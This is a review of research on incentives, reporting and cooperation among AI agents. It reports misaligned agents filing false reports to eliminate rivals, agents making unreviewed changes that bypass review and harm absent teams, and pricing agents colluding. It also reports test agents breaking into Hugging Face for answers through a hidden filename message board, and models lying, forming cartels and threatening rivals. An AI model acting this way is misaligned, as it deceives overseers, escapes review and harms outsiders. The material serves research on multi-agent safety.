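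Half the agents in each population were compliant and half were misaligned. The researchers made one kind of misaligned agent by fine-tuning the model Qwen3-Next-80B on bad advice and insecure code unrelated to these settings. They fine-tuned the matching compliant agents on good advice and secure code. Each simulation lasted 15 rounds, and the researchers ran every condition with eight random seeds. In the first test, a single report from any agent removed its target, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

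In the social media and chatbot settings, the misaligned agents filed a much larger share of false reports than the compliant ones, without being trained to. Some stated their motive in their written reasoning, including one that decided to report a rival with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Because of the false reports, agents that had broken no rule disappeared nearly as fast as those that had.

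The prompts may have encouraged this. They told agents that reports could lead to a ban, and in the chatbot setting they asked every agent to consider its leaderboard rank and whether to report its last opponent. But the compliant agents received the same prompts and abused reporting far less. A second model, GPT-OSS-120B, also filed mostly false reports after the same kind of fine-tuning.

In the fishing setting, the misaligned agents' reports were mostly accurate, which Ye and Steinhardt explain by self-interest. The most damaging rivals in the lake are those that overfish, so even a selfish agent has a good reason to report them. The stock regrows by at most 225 fish per round, and one agent taking its limit of 100 uses up almost half of that. On social media, an honest rival takes votes just as a dishonest one does, so removing either helps the agent that reports it.

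The difference does not seem to be due to fishing having more offenders to report. In samples that the researchers checked with a second judge, the main judge had flagged about 55% of agents in both the fishing and chatbot settings. But fishing agents could see everyone's last catch, which made offences easier to spot. Self-interest does not fully protect against false reports, since removing an honest fisher also leaves more fish for the rest. When the researchers instead told agents to win at any cost, without mentioning reports, they filed so many false reports in the fishing setting that most of the population was gone within three rounds.

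### A score for reliable reporting

Ye and Steinhardt then looked for a way to keep reporting useful. In their simplest remedy, Checked, a small language model examines each report and removes the target only if it finds a clear violation. This improved the results in all 12 combinations of setting and type of misaligned agent. But false reporters face no penalty, so they can try again in the next round. Backfire removes any agent whose report fails the check, which deters abuse but punishes an honest mistake as harshly as deliberate, repeated false reports.

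Their preferred mechanism, EscRepVote, keeps a reliability score for each agent:

reliability = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × (1 + 2 + … + f)).

Here v is the number of the agent's reports that passed the check, f is the number that failed, and k sets how heavily failures count. Every agent starts with a score of 2/3. Each report adds the reporter's score to the target's suspicion total, and the checking model examines the target only when that total reaches 2/3. One report from a new agent therefore triggers a check, but a known false reporter must report the target repeatedly or have other agents report it too. After a check, the mechanism updates the reporters' scores and resets the total.

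The table compares this with RepVote, a simpler version in which every failed report counts once. The table assumes k = 3 and an agent with no successful reports so far.

| Failed reports | Score under RepVote | Score under EscRepVote | Successful reports needed to return to 2/3 under EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 36 |

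RepVote lets an agent keep its influence by mixing true and false reports, because two successes always make up for one failure. With escalating penalties, each failure takes more successes to offset than the last, so no fixed mixture preserves the agent's influence. If one agent falsely reports the same rival in each of 15 rounds, nobody else joins in, and each failed check counts as one failure, the agent triggers checks only in rounds 1, 3, 7 and 14.

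At the same rate of detecting violators, the best mechanism halved the share of compliant agents that the original rule removed. Ye and Steinhardt summarise each mechanism with a number that compares detection with wrongful removal. A value of 1 is no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better:

| Mechanism | Social media, fine-tuned | Chatbot, fine-tuned | Fishing, fine-tuned | Chatbot, told to win at any cost | Chatbot, told to abuse reports |
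|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove on any report | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 | 2.18 | 0.74 |
| Checked | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 | **5.07** | 1.36 |
| Backfire | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 | 3.87 | **6.83** |
| RepVote | 2.30 | 1.41 | **7.65** | 3.35 | 1.62 |
| EscRepVote | **2.76** | **2.39** | 4.47 | 3.93 | 1.83 |

EscRepVote came first in only four of the 12 combinations, but second in another seven. Its advantage is that it never does very badly, which matters to a designer who doesn't know what kind of agents will take part.

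### Where the score fails

EscRepVote did much worse than Backfire against chatbot agents that the researchers had explicitly told to abuse reports. When nearly every misaligned agent lies, a false report is strong evidence of misalignment, and Backfire acts on it immediately. EscRepVote only takes away the liar's influence, so the liar stays until a more reliable agent reports it for breaking some other rule.

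In the fishing setting with fine-tuned agents, RepVote did better than EscRepVote. Most reports were accurate, so heavy penalties for failed ones may have silenced useful reporters. EscRepVote needed less checking than Checked in eight of the 12 combinations, but 71% more in the social media setting when agents were explicitly told to abuse reports.

The scoring may also wrongly penalize mechanisms that remove liars. An agent counts as a violator only if it broke a written rule, and the social media rules cover the content of advertisements, not reports. An agent that posts honest advertisements but files false reports can therefore count as compliant, and removing it can count as a mistake.

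All these mechanisms except the original rule depend on a checking model with only 0.6 billion parameters, and Ye and Steinhardt did not test agents that try to deceive it. An agent that could word its posts so that they appear to break no rules, or make its accusations convincing, would keep a high score and could misuse it. The populations were also closed, whereas on an open platform an agent with a very low score could return under a new name and start again at 2/3. Some misaligned agents also sent private messages asking others to report a rival. Because the mechanism adds reporters' scores together, several agents working together could keep triggering checks after each had lost most of its influence.

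## Can cooperation among agents harm those outside it?

Cooperation can benefit every agent that takes part and still harm others. For example, when several agents agree to report an honest rival, the rival loses. Cooperation among some agents at the expense of others is called collusion. An incentive that looks fair to the agents exchanging it can look like a bribe to the agent left out.

Suppose agent A wants agent B to change a setting that agent C also relies on. The change is worth 3 to A, costs B 1 in effort and costs C 5. A pays B 2 to make it:

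| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No change** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **A pays B 2 for the change** | +1 | +1 | −5 | −3 |

A and B both gain, and the payment is fair in Chelărescu's sense because it more than covers what B gives up. LIO would reinforce the deal because the harm to C does not affect the training of A or B.

C could stop the deal if it could also pay B. A would offer at most 3, which leaves B with a gain of 2, so C could pay B slightly more than 2 to leave the setting alone and still save almost 3. But B would then have a reason to threaten harmful changes in order to be paid for not making them. In many systems, C is a customer, or a team with no agent present, and has no way to pay.

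### Favours that bypass review

Agents can also harm an outsider by helping each other without payment. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein, 2026) studied pairs of language-model agents working as programmers in a shared code repository. The two agents, here called Alice and Bob, each have their own tasks and own certain files. The system blocks agents from editing files they don't own, and they are instructed to send such changes to a reviewer, which approves only harmless ones.

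After two warm-up tasks, the reviewer stops answering for the remaining ten. All of Alice's tasks require a change to one of Bob's files, while Bob needs nothing from Alice. Bob earns points only for its own work, so it gains nothing by helping.

Choudhury and colleagues define a favour as an unreviewed change an agent makes that another agent's task needs but its own does not. The agent is allowed to edit its own files, so a favour breaks no access rule, but it bypasses the review that protects other teams. Some of those teams have services that depend on the same files but have no agent in the repository to object.

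Five of the ten tasks are traps, in which the obvious change breaks an absent team's service but a safe alternative exists. In one, Alice's service needs to fetch 1,000 records at a time, but Bob's file limits everyone to 100. Raising the shared limit would break the absent team's service, so the safe change is to add a separate limit for Alice's service.

Across 400 runs with four models, 58.8% contained at least one favour, and 43.7% of favours on trap tasks harmed an absent team. The table separates runs by their warm-up tasks. In some runs, Alice needed only harmless changes. In others, the obvious changes were harmful, and the reviewer rejected them.

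| Model | Tasks with a favour, harmless / harmful warm-up | Trap-task favours that did harm, harmless / harmful warm-up |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 70.2% / 67.2% | 49.7% / 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 60.4% / 41.8% | 70.3% / 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 43.2% / 34.0% | 75.2% / 42.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 29.0% / 29.2% | 0.0% / 1.4% |

Three of the models did less harm after seeing the reviewer reject harmful changes. Claude did favours less often than the others and almost always chose a safe version. The combined figure of 43.7% therefore describes none of the models well. It is also weak evidence about ordinary programming, because the researchers designed the traps so that the obvious change would do harm, and the tests that agents could run did not reveal the damage.

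The favours depended on the reviewer being absent and Bob having time to spare. In a smaller test with GPT-6 Luna, where the reviewer always answered, there were no favours, and Alice's success rate rose from 54% to 93%. Bob did favours on 86% of tasks when it had 15 turns per task, but on none when it had four. Instructing it to help raised the rate to 87% even with four turns, so Bob had been able to help but had put its own work first. Payment might have the same effect, but the experiment did not test this.

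### Feedback and penalties

Choudhury and colleagues then looked for ways to reduce the harm without stopping the help. They ran GPT-6 Luna on 200 trap tasks under each of four conditions, three of which were interventions. In the first intervention, every agent lost 10 points for each test that an absent team's service failed, the same number it earned for passing one of its own tests. In the other two, agents lost no points but received a report after each task. One report listed the failures and the files that caused them, and the other also identified the exact change responsible. The counts below are calculated from the percentages in the paper.

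| Condition | Favours | Harmful | Harmless | Harmful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 155 | 68 | 87 | 43.9% |
| Penalty for harm | 141 | 34 | 107 | 24.1% |
| Report naming the files | 165 | 42 | 123 | 25.5% |
| Report naming the exact change | 174 | 36 | 138 | 20.7% |

The penalty reduced cooperation as well as harm. In one case, Bob safely changed how long a service kept its logs without the penalty, but with it, Bob only approved the proposal and left the change to the absent reviewer. With feedback, agents did favours at least as often as before and chose safe ones more often.

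The penalty protected absent teams about as well as the detailed report did, with 34 harmful favours compared with 36, but agents got more help with the report. The comparison does not isolate the effect of losing points, because agents in the penalty condition also received a running record of the harm they had caused. Both approaches require somebody to write tests for the absent teams' services, which is difficult when nobody knows who depends on a file.

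Instructions stopped the favours only when they applied to the helper. Telling agents to send requests only to the reviewer ended direct requests to Bob, but Bob could still see Alice's requests in a shared channel and volunteered to act on them. Favours fell from 86% of tasks to 61%, and the harmful share of favours on trap tasks barely changed. Telling agents to make only the changes their own tasks needed ended the favours, but Alice's work could not be finished while the reviewer was absent.

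### Sellers that keep prices high

Cooperation that benefits sellers in a market harms their customers. Concern about pricing software predates language models. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that in German petrol markets with two or three competitors, margins rose by about 36% after the competitors adopted pricing algorithms.

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language-model agents would keep prices high without being told to. Three sellers offered identical goods that cost 10 to supply. In each of ten rounds, every seller posted a price and could send the others a short message. The seller with the lowest price won the sale, and sellers who tied shared the profit.

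If all three sellers charge 15, they share a profit of 5, or about 1.67 each. If only one cuts its price to 14, it earns 4. If all three drop to 11, each earns only about 0.33. The sellers therefore face a social dilemma, but here defection helps the customer.

Huang and colleagues counted a run as collusive if prices rose over the ten rounds or the winning price stayed at 15 or more. They ran each of three prompts five times:

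| Prompt | Collusive runs |
|---|---|
| Describes the market and asks for maximum total profit | 1 of 5 |
| Also advises valuing long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| Also gives the seller a patient, reward-seeking persona | 3 of 5 |

The persona may have made collusion more likely, but five runs per prompt are too few to establish this. Even if the prompt had no effect, three collusive runs among the last ten would all fall under the same prompt about one time in six.

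Huang and colleagues call this tacit collusion, which normally means keeping prices high without an agreement. But the sellers could talk, and in one of their case studies they formed an explicit cartel. The test also measures only prices. *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026) argues that high prices alone cannot show collusion, because collusion depends on whether the other sellers would punish one that undercut them. Huang and colleagues include this condition in their definition but do not test it in the pricing experiment.

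According to *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026), earlier work by Fish and colleagues found that pricing agents avoided cutting prices partly because they expected retaliation, and that behaviour resembling punishment followed price cuts.

### Favours that shut out a third agent

In another of Huang and colleagues' experiments, agents use favours to form an alliance. Agents A, B and C queue in that order for one computer. Each has a six-hour job followed by a four-hour job. The first 20 hours of computer time cost $30 each, and every hour after that costs $150. Each agent starts with $180, exactly enough for the first job at the $30 rate, and earns $500 for completing it. An agent that has just finished a job can move one other agent to the front of the queue.

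If nobody uses this option, all three finish the first job and none can afford the second. But if A moves C ahead of B and C then moves A ahead of B, A and C finish both jobs in exactly 20 hours. B gets no cheap time and can't afford to start.

A used the option after its first job in four of six trials, and it never chose B. In its written reasoning, A sometimes described C as an ally. C moved A forward in four trials and B in two. These favours act as incentives because C has a reason to return a favour that helped it, and B is worse off as a result.

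Charging $80 for each use weakened the alliance, and the usual order became A, C, A, with C's second job left undone. Huang and colleagues report fewer cases of monopolisation, which they define as some agents using all the cheap hours while another can't finish. But by their stated prices, B was no better off, because its first job needed six hours and only four cheap ones remained. Six expensive hours would have cost $900.

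### Do instructions prevent collusion?

Huang and colleagues say that warnings and rules in prompts often fail to prevent such outcomes. The conference abstract *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* concludes that existing safeguards for individual agents are not enough. But none of the three pricing prompts told the sellers not to collude.

A different experiment tested instructions directly. Five agents shared 20 units of computing power, and if they asked for more than 20 in total, the system cut every agent's share sharply. If each agent asks for 4 units, each gets 4. If one asks for 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get about 2.8. If all ask for 8, each gets 2. Telling agents to put the shared limit before their own work reduced the excess demand but did not eliminate it. Because the agents in this experiment failed to cooperate, the result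 does not show that instructions fail to stop collusion.

Other evidence suggests that instructions can reduce collusion. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a simple instruction to avoid collusion brought prices close to marginal cost in most pairings, below the level self-interested competitors would normally reach. Pairing different kinds of agents also weakened collusion. But a firm that profits from high prices has little reason to include such an instruction, so someone else would have to require it and check that the firm complies.

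Training can also push agents towards collusion. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels and threatened rivals in a simulated business competition after Anthropic trained them to resist hostile agents. Anthropic attributed this to that training and to other business-specific training, and the behaviour disappeared in a later model trained without either. Protecting an agent from exploitation may therefore put others at risk.

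### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They were looking for the answers to the test, which they were meant to take independently. In August, OpenAI researchers told a security conference that the agents had coordinated through unintended channels and had begun to call themselves a "swarm".

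Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, describes how the agents compromised a package manager, a system for distributing software, and used filenames in it as a hidden message board. They shared ways of breaking in, and one agent reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing so.

The agents influenced one another by sharing information and by example, not by paying each other. The incident therefore shows that agents can work together to harm an outsider without an incentive channel, but it is not evidence about such channels.

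It is unclear how strongly the agents influenced one another. Anderson points out that an agent would probably not have found the message board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. The agents on the board may therefore have been the ones already most willing to attack, and may have used their peers' behaviour as a justification. Sharing methods probably mattered too, since it may have let some agents carry out attacks they could not have managed alone.

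An attack was also easier in the test because OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring systems and was using models that refused fewer cybersecurity requests. Anderson reports that OpenAI believes training agents to work under a coordinating agent had made them more likely to defer to other agents. He wrote before outside investigations had finished, and he calls his claims about the incident somewhat speculative.

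### What can toy games show?

Most experiments on incentives use small games with learners trained from scratch. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* argues that such games, when played by current language models, say little about how advanced agents will behave in real settings. It gives four reasons:

- The games are too simple for their results to carry over to complex situations, while more complex games make it hard to tell a cooperative agent from one that is merely good at reasoning.
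- Small changes in wording can change a model's behaviour, and its training data probably includes discussions of the famous games.
- Current models do not pursue goals very consistently, so a model that cooperates may just be bad at finding the selfish strategy.
- A model may behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested.

The foundation proposes studying individual properties instead, such as how easily other agents can exploit an agent or whether it keeps its commitments. Researchers would measure each property in many tasks and work out how it affects the outcome when agents interact. A 2026 conference abstract, *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, adds properties that appear only when agents interact.

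The third reason applies less to experiments with LIO, because LIO trains its learners directly to raise their reward. But these experiments still use simple games, so they are better at showing that a harm can arise than at predicting how often it will.

Choudhury and colleagues answer part of the objection by using programming tasks instead of a familiar game. They paired each trap with an otherwise identical task in which the same change was harmless, and they checked that the agents saw none of the benchmark's special terms. In another version, based on real open-source repositories, agents did favours on 69.8% of tasks. But that version had no absent team, so the evidence of harm comes only from repositories written for the experiment. The agents may also have recognised either version as a test.

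Huang and colleagues cover 15 scenarios, so their findings depend less on any one game. Their pricing experiment still uses a simple textbook market, and its results vary between prompts, which is the kind of sensitivity to wording that the foundation warns about. The Hugging Face attack had a real victim, but there was no comparison group without the message board.

The foundation still thinks simulations are useful for testing whether agents with known properties interact as predicted, and one of Choudhury and colleagues' tests resembles this. If Bob tends to help whenever it sees that Alice needs something, hiding Alice's requests should prevent most favours. When the researchers replaced the shared channel with direct messages, favours fell from 86% of tasks to 20%, and Bob did them only when asked directly. On trap tasks, a third of the remaining favours still harmed an absent team.

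## What protects a cooperating agent, and what does it cost?

An agent that always defects in the prison-sentence version of the Prisoner's Dilemma never gets less than −2. To do better, it may have to cooperate before it knows whether its partner will, and if the partner then defects, it gets −3. Roman, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Accumulating Risk Capital Through Investing in Cooperation*, prove that an agent cannot be both fully safe and fully open to cooperation, but that in a long game it can gain almost all of the benefit by taking a small risk.

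### Risking only what cooperation has earned

Roman and colleagues measure safety against the minimax value, the most an agent can guarantee itself whatever the others do, which here is −2. A strategy is ε-safe if its expected result is never more than ε below that value.

In this game, cooperating always lowers an agent's payoff by 1, and its partner's cooperation always raises it by 2. An agent willing to lose at most ε can therefore cooperate in the first round with probability at most ε. If ε is 0 and its partner is waiting for it to cooperate first, neither ever cooperates.

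In later rounds the agent can also risk whatever its partner's cooperation has earned it. Roman and colleagues call the amount it can afford to lose its risk capital. Suppose the agent starts with 0.01, and its partner cooperates in each round with the probability that the agent used in the round before:

| Round | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 11 | 13 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Chance that the agent cooperates** | 1% | 2% | 4% | 8% | 16% | 32% | 64% | 100% |

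In the even rounds up to 14, the cautious agent has nothing left to risk and collects the return on its last move. From round 17 on, it can risk cooperating every time. Over 100 rounds it gains about 85 compared with mutual defection, while an agent that cooperated from the start would gain 98. Against a partner that always defects, the cautious agent loses 0.01 on average, and the agent that cooperates from the start loses 100. If the cautious agent started with 1 to risk instead of 0.01, its gain would rise to 97 and its greatest expected loss to 1.

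The proof limits how fast cooperation can grow. If αₖ is the agent's probability of cooperating in round k, safety requires

αₖ ≤ αₖ₋₁ + C × αₖ₋₂,

where C compares the return on cooperation with the amount at risk. The limit grows exponentially, so the number of cautious rounds depends on ε but not on the length of the game. In this game C is 2 and the limit doubles every round, which means at least seven cautious rounds for a stake of 0.01. The example takes longer because the limit ignores what the agent gives up each time it cooperates.

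The guarantee holds only on average. An agent that cooperates with 1% probability still loses the full 1 whenever it cooperates against a defector.

Roman and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm, ARCTIC. The agent chooses its best reply to a mixture of two beliefs, putting weight ε on its partner returning cooperation and weight 1 − ε on its partner doing as much harm to the agent as it can. After each round, the agent raises ε by the amount its expected payoff exceeded the minimax value, or lowers ε by the shortfall, and caps ε at 1.

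They trained neural networks on a Prisoner's Dilemma in which 100 rounds of mutual cooperation are worth 75 to each player and 100 rounds of mutual defection are worth 25. The table gives average scores over three training runs:

| Agent | Against a defector | Against a copy of itself |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learner | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Expects its partner to return cooperation | 9.9 | 55.2 |
| ARCTIC, no initial capital | 24.8 | 34.1 |
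| ARCTIC, initial capital of 1 | 24.6 | 45.4 |

Giving ARCTIC some capital at the start lowered its score against the defector by about 0.2 and raised its score with a copy of itself by about 11. In Stag Hunt, the same change lowered its score against the defector by about 0.3 and raised its score with a copy from 27.0 to 73.4. But ARCTIC still fell well short of full cooperation, because two cautious agents each wait for the other to take the risk.

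Keeping such an account could protect a worker whose partner stops paying. If going to the lever costs 1 and pays 1.1, ten paid trips build up a capital of 1, and a single unpaid trip uses it up. The worker would then stop instead of carrying on out of habit. But Roman and colleagues did not test ARCTIC with payments, and a worker would need to know what it could safely earn by refusing.

The method does not protect an agent from a poor bargain. In Press and Dyson's example of extortion, the victim gets 1.91, more than the 1 it could guarantee itself, so its account keeps growing even though its partner takes three times as much of the gain. Roman and colleagues acknowledge that their agent could accept less than its fair share in this way.

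### Caring about the gap

Inequity aversion makes an agent respond to unequal shares directly. In the formula that Hughes and colleagues adapted from behavioural economics, agent i learns from

uᵢ = rᵢ − α × (average amount by which others are ahead) − β × (average amount by which others are behind).

Here rᵢ is the agent's own reward, α is the strength of its envy and β is the strength of its guilt. Since agents collect apples at different moments, the formula compares running totals in which recent rewards count for more. The results were strongest with α at 5 and β at 0.05. Delaying the signal removed the benefit.

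Guilt protects an agent's partners more than the agent itself. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperator finishes 3 ahead, so a β above 1/3 makes cooperation the better reply. A selfish partner has no such reason to cooperate. The guilty agent can defect against a defector without guilt, because it does not finish ahead. In Cleanup, it cannot withhold cooperation from a free-rider alone, because cleaning the river grows apples for everyone. In groups of five guilty agents, two cleaned consistently.

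Envy might protect a worker from being underpaid, although Hughes and colleagues did not test it with payments. Suppose a worker in two-player Escape Room has an α of 5 and receives p from the other agent's reward of 10. The worker ends with p − 1 and its partner with 10 − p. By the formula, going to the lever is worthwhile only if

(p − 1) − 5 × (11 − 2p) > 0,

which requires p to be above about 5.1. The worker would refuse any offer that left it far short of an equal split, including offers that an extortioner's victim would accept. It would also turn down every payment between 1 and 5.1, although each of them would leave both agents better off. Under LIO's cap of 2, it would never go to the lever at all.

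### Cooperating until the partner stops

Reciprocity reduces this drawback by making an agent's cooperation depend on how its partner behaves. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (Morri, Abusitta et al., 2026) introduces an agent that learns to do this from its own reward alone. The method, RQA, builds on the Q-function, which estimates future reward given the agent's action and its partner's.

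The agent learns to predict how its partner will respond to each action. It then uses its own Q-function to estimate the reward it would get in its partner's place. A cooperative policy maximises the agent's own reward plus this estimate, and a defecting policy maximises the agent's reward minus the estimate.

In this Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 0. Suppose the agent weights its own reward and its partner's equally. With a cooperator, cooperating is worth 3 + 3 = 6 and defecting is worth 4 + 0 = 4. With a defector, cooperating is worth 0 + 4 = 4 and defecting is worth 1 + 1 = 2. The cooperative policy therefore cooperates with any partner, so a selfish one can exploit it.

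Morri and colleagues confirmed this with a partner trained by PPO, a standard learning algorithm. The always-cooperative agent averaged 0.7 and the PPO agent 3.7. In Stag Hunt, they averaged 2.9 and 3.8. In the Traveler's Dilemma, each player names a number from 2 to 10, and both receive the lower number, plus 2 for the player who named it and minus 2 for the other. The always-cooperative agent averaged 4.9 in this game and the PPO agent 8.5.

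The full method therefore switches between the two policies. The agent keeps a running total of how much worse its partner's actions were than it would expect from a cooperator. When the total passes a threshold, the agent defects for K rounds, resets the total and goes back to cooperating.

The table gives the pair's total reward when both agents learned at the same time:

| Game | Two PPO agents | Switching RQA with PPO | Maximum |
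|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2 | 5.99 | 6 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 7.98 | 8 |
| Traveler's Dilemma | 14 | 16.8 | 20 |

A total of 5.99 in this Prisoner's Dilemma means that both agents cooperated almost all the time, because a defector and a cooperator get only 4 between them. In many other games, the total can be high even when one agent exploits the other.

PPO is a selfish learner that doesn't know the rule. An attacker that does know it could defect m times before passing the threshold, gaining 1 each time, and then lose 2 in each of the K rounds of punishment. It would gain overall whenever m is more than 2K. A high threshold makes the agent more tolerant of accidents but also lets an attacker defect more times before punishment starts.

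Punishment helped less in CleanUp-Lite, a two-player version of Cleanup in which agents can freeze each other for five rounds. The switching agent tried to freeze its partner about 60,000 times during training, versus about 11,000 for a cooperative RQA agent playing a copy of itself. The pair's total was 16 with switching, 18 with the always-cooperative version and 14 for two PPO agents, but the results varied too much between runs to rank them firmly. Morri and colleagues conclude that switching helps less when the main difficulty is coordination. They also restrict the method to two players, since in a larger group the agent would need to work out who had defected and punish only the defector.

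### Teaching reciprocity to language models

Advantage Alignment, which Piche and colleagues used on language models, builds reciprocity into training instead of adding a switch. Ordinary training reinforces an action according to its advantage, meaning how much better it turned out than expected. Advantage Alignment replaces agent 1's advantage with

agent 1's advantage + β × (agent 2's advantage) × (sum of agent 1's past advantages).

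The sum weights recent rounds more heavily. Here, β sets the strength of the extra term, which works against agent 2 when agent 1 has been doing badly.

Piche and colleagues compared three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in Trust-and-Split, their game of dividing coins after an exchange of messages. They trained one version on its own reward, one on the sum of both players' rewards, and one with Advantage Alignment. The table gives average rewards per round over eight training runs:

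| Training | With a copy of itself | Against the greedy model | Greedy model's reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (greedy) | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Sum of rewards | 49.9 | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment | 41.6 | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Compared with the greedy model, the Advantage Alignment model lost 1.3 against a greedy partner and gained about 14 with a copy of itself. The model trained on the sum of rewards gained more with its copy but lost 10 against the greedy partner. In a similar game without messages, Advantage Alignment lost 0.5 against a player that always demanded everything and gained about 27 with a copy. Advantage Alignment's losses are small, as in Roman and colleagues' example, because the agent risks a little at the start and stops when its partner does not respond.

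The training is less dependable than these averages suggest. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play. With the same settings on another model, Olmo 3 7B Instruct, all three runs broke down into malformed output after roughly 400 steps. Training, though not the finished model, also requires the other agent's advantages, which a developer has when a model plays copies of itself but not when the partner belongs to someone else.

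Prompting an agent to reciprocate takes less compute than training it to. When Piche and colleagues prompted an untrained model this way, it played something like tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest of the three games, but did not cooperate robustly in the other two.

### Putting the payment in writing

Unlike a player in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a worker that depends on payment faces the problem that its partner can change the terms after it has learned to work. In *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022), agents solve this problem with binding contracts. Before an episode, one agent proposes a rule for transferring reward, and any other agent can veto it. If all accept, the game's program makes the transfers automatically. Agents can still act as they like, but they cannot avoid the transfers.

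In the prison-sentence game, one such contract makes any defector pay the other player 1.5:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | −1, −1 | −1.5, −1.5 |
| **Defect** | −1.5, −1.5 | −2, −2 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5, whatever the other agent does. Both agents would accept the contract because it leaves them with −1 instead of the −2 they would get without it.

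Christoffersen and colleagues prove that if agents can choose from a wide enough range of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium has the highest possible total reward. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is one in which no agent could gain by changing its policy at any point in the game, so it excludes empty threats. The proof has two parts:

1. The proposer can never get more than the best total minus what the others would earn without a contract, since otherwise somebody would veto.
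2. It can reach this limit with a contract that makes every departure from the best joint policy unprofitable, so it has no reason to propose anything less efficient.

With contracts, a worker can also tell when it is unpaid. A LIO recipient cannot see its partner's incentive function, so it may go on working after the payments stop. In the contract game, agents observe the contract in force as part of the state, so they can learn to work under a contract and stay at the start without one.

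The experiments used groups of two, four and eight agents, with five runs for each method. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, contracts produced full cooperation at every group size, while agents that could only give gifts ended near mutual defection. In larger groups playing Cleanup, ordinary training did worse because agents had to learn which contracts to accept before they knew how to play under them. The researchers' method, MOCA, spends nine-tenths of training on randomly chosen contracts, then fixes how the agents play and teaches them which contracts to propose and accept. In nearly all the tests on Harvest, Cleanup and a traffic game, MOCA did at least as well as a central controller trained to maximise total reward.

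However, the agent that proposes a contract can keep the entire gain. In two-player Escape Room, if both agents would otherwise stay at the start, the proposer can take all 9 and leave the other agent with 0. The other agent loses nothing by accepting, so this is not exploitation. Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of transfers, but this could lower the agents' total reward.

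Sharing the right to propose has problems too. The proof requires a single proposer. With two or more, the outcome can be inefficient, because an agent may use its own contract to strengthen its position before another makes an offer. Jackson and Wilkie's players had a similar problem when both made promises. In *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark for language models, every agent designs a contract, and the agents then choose one by a vote in which each can approve several.

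Contracts also need terms that a program can check, which the researchers wrote by hand. In Cleanup, the contract pays up to 0.2 for each piece of waste removed. Paying agents for firing the cleaning beam would reward misses as well as hits. In Harvest, the contract charges agents for eating an apple with fewer than four other apples nearby. The general proof assumes that contracts can depend on every agent's actions, but a simpler contract is enough if the game's state shows who departed from the plan. The researchers assume throughout that contracts are enforced, so the results do not cover an agent that can refuse to pay.

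### Choosing whom to trust

When no one can enforce a contract, agents can protect themselves by avoiding partners that have behaved badly. In *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019), learning agents chose partners for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma using information about past behaviour. The population began by defecting and eventually cooperated. It needed some agents that played tit-for-tat to keep the defectors in check. The agents providing this protection earned less than full cooperators at certain stages.

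*The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026) reports that letting agents identify each other could hinder cooperation. Many agents choose to play with a cooperator, so it has to learn how to respond to each of them. A defector learns faster because few agents choose it, and it only has to learn to defect against the partner it picks.

Reputation can also reward an agent for pretending to be trustworthy. Chelărescu warns that a hostile agent could cooperate to gain trust and then do more damage. According to *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (2023), earlier work on partner choice based an agent's reputation only on its latest action, which makes trust easy to regain.

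Suppose agents in the prison-sentence game cooperate only with partners whose last move was cooperative. An agent that betrays a cooperator gets 0 instead of −1. To restore its reputation, it must then cooperate with a partner that defects, which gives it −3 instead of −1. It gains 1 and loses 2, so betrayal leaves it worse off if every round matters equally. But if the payoffs in one round are more than twice as large as usual, the agent can come out ahead by betraying its partner in that round and restoring its reputation in the next, when payoffs are back to normal. If agents checked more of a partner's past moves, a betrayer would lose more while restoring its reputation, but an honest agent that defected once by accident would also suffer for longer.

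Agents can instead learn their own rules for reputation, but the scores may be hard for anyone else to interpret. *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2026) describes ten agents that could each help another at some loss to itself. One agent always cooperated with partners whose score was above −0.3 and defected against those below −0.6. Yet cooperation lowered the partner's score by about 1, and defection raised it by about 1. The paper reports that this arrangement was stable, but a designer who took the score to measure trustworthiness would read it backwards.

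One way to detect pretence is to check whether an agent behaves differently when it thinks nobody is watching. *SODE* (2026) tells a language model in one condition that future partners will see its choice, and in another that its choice is anonymous. A large difference in cooperation would suggest that the model is protecting its reputation. A small difference would be weaker evidence of trustworthiness, because a model that recognised the test could behave the same in both conditions.

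### Trusting a planner

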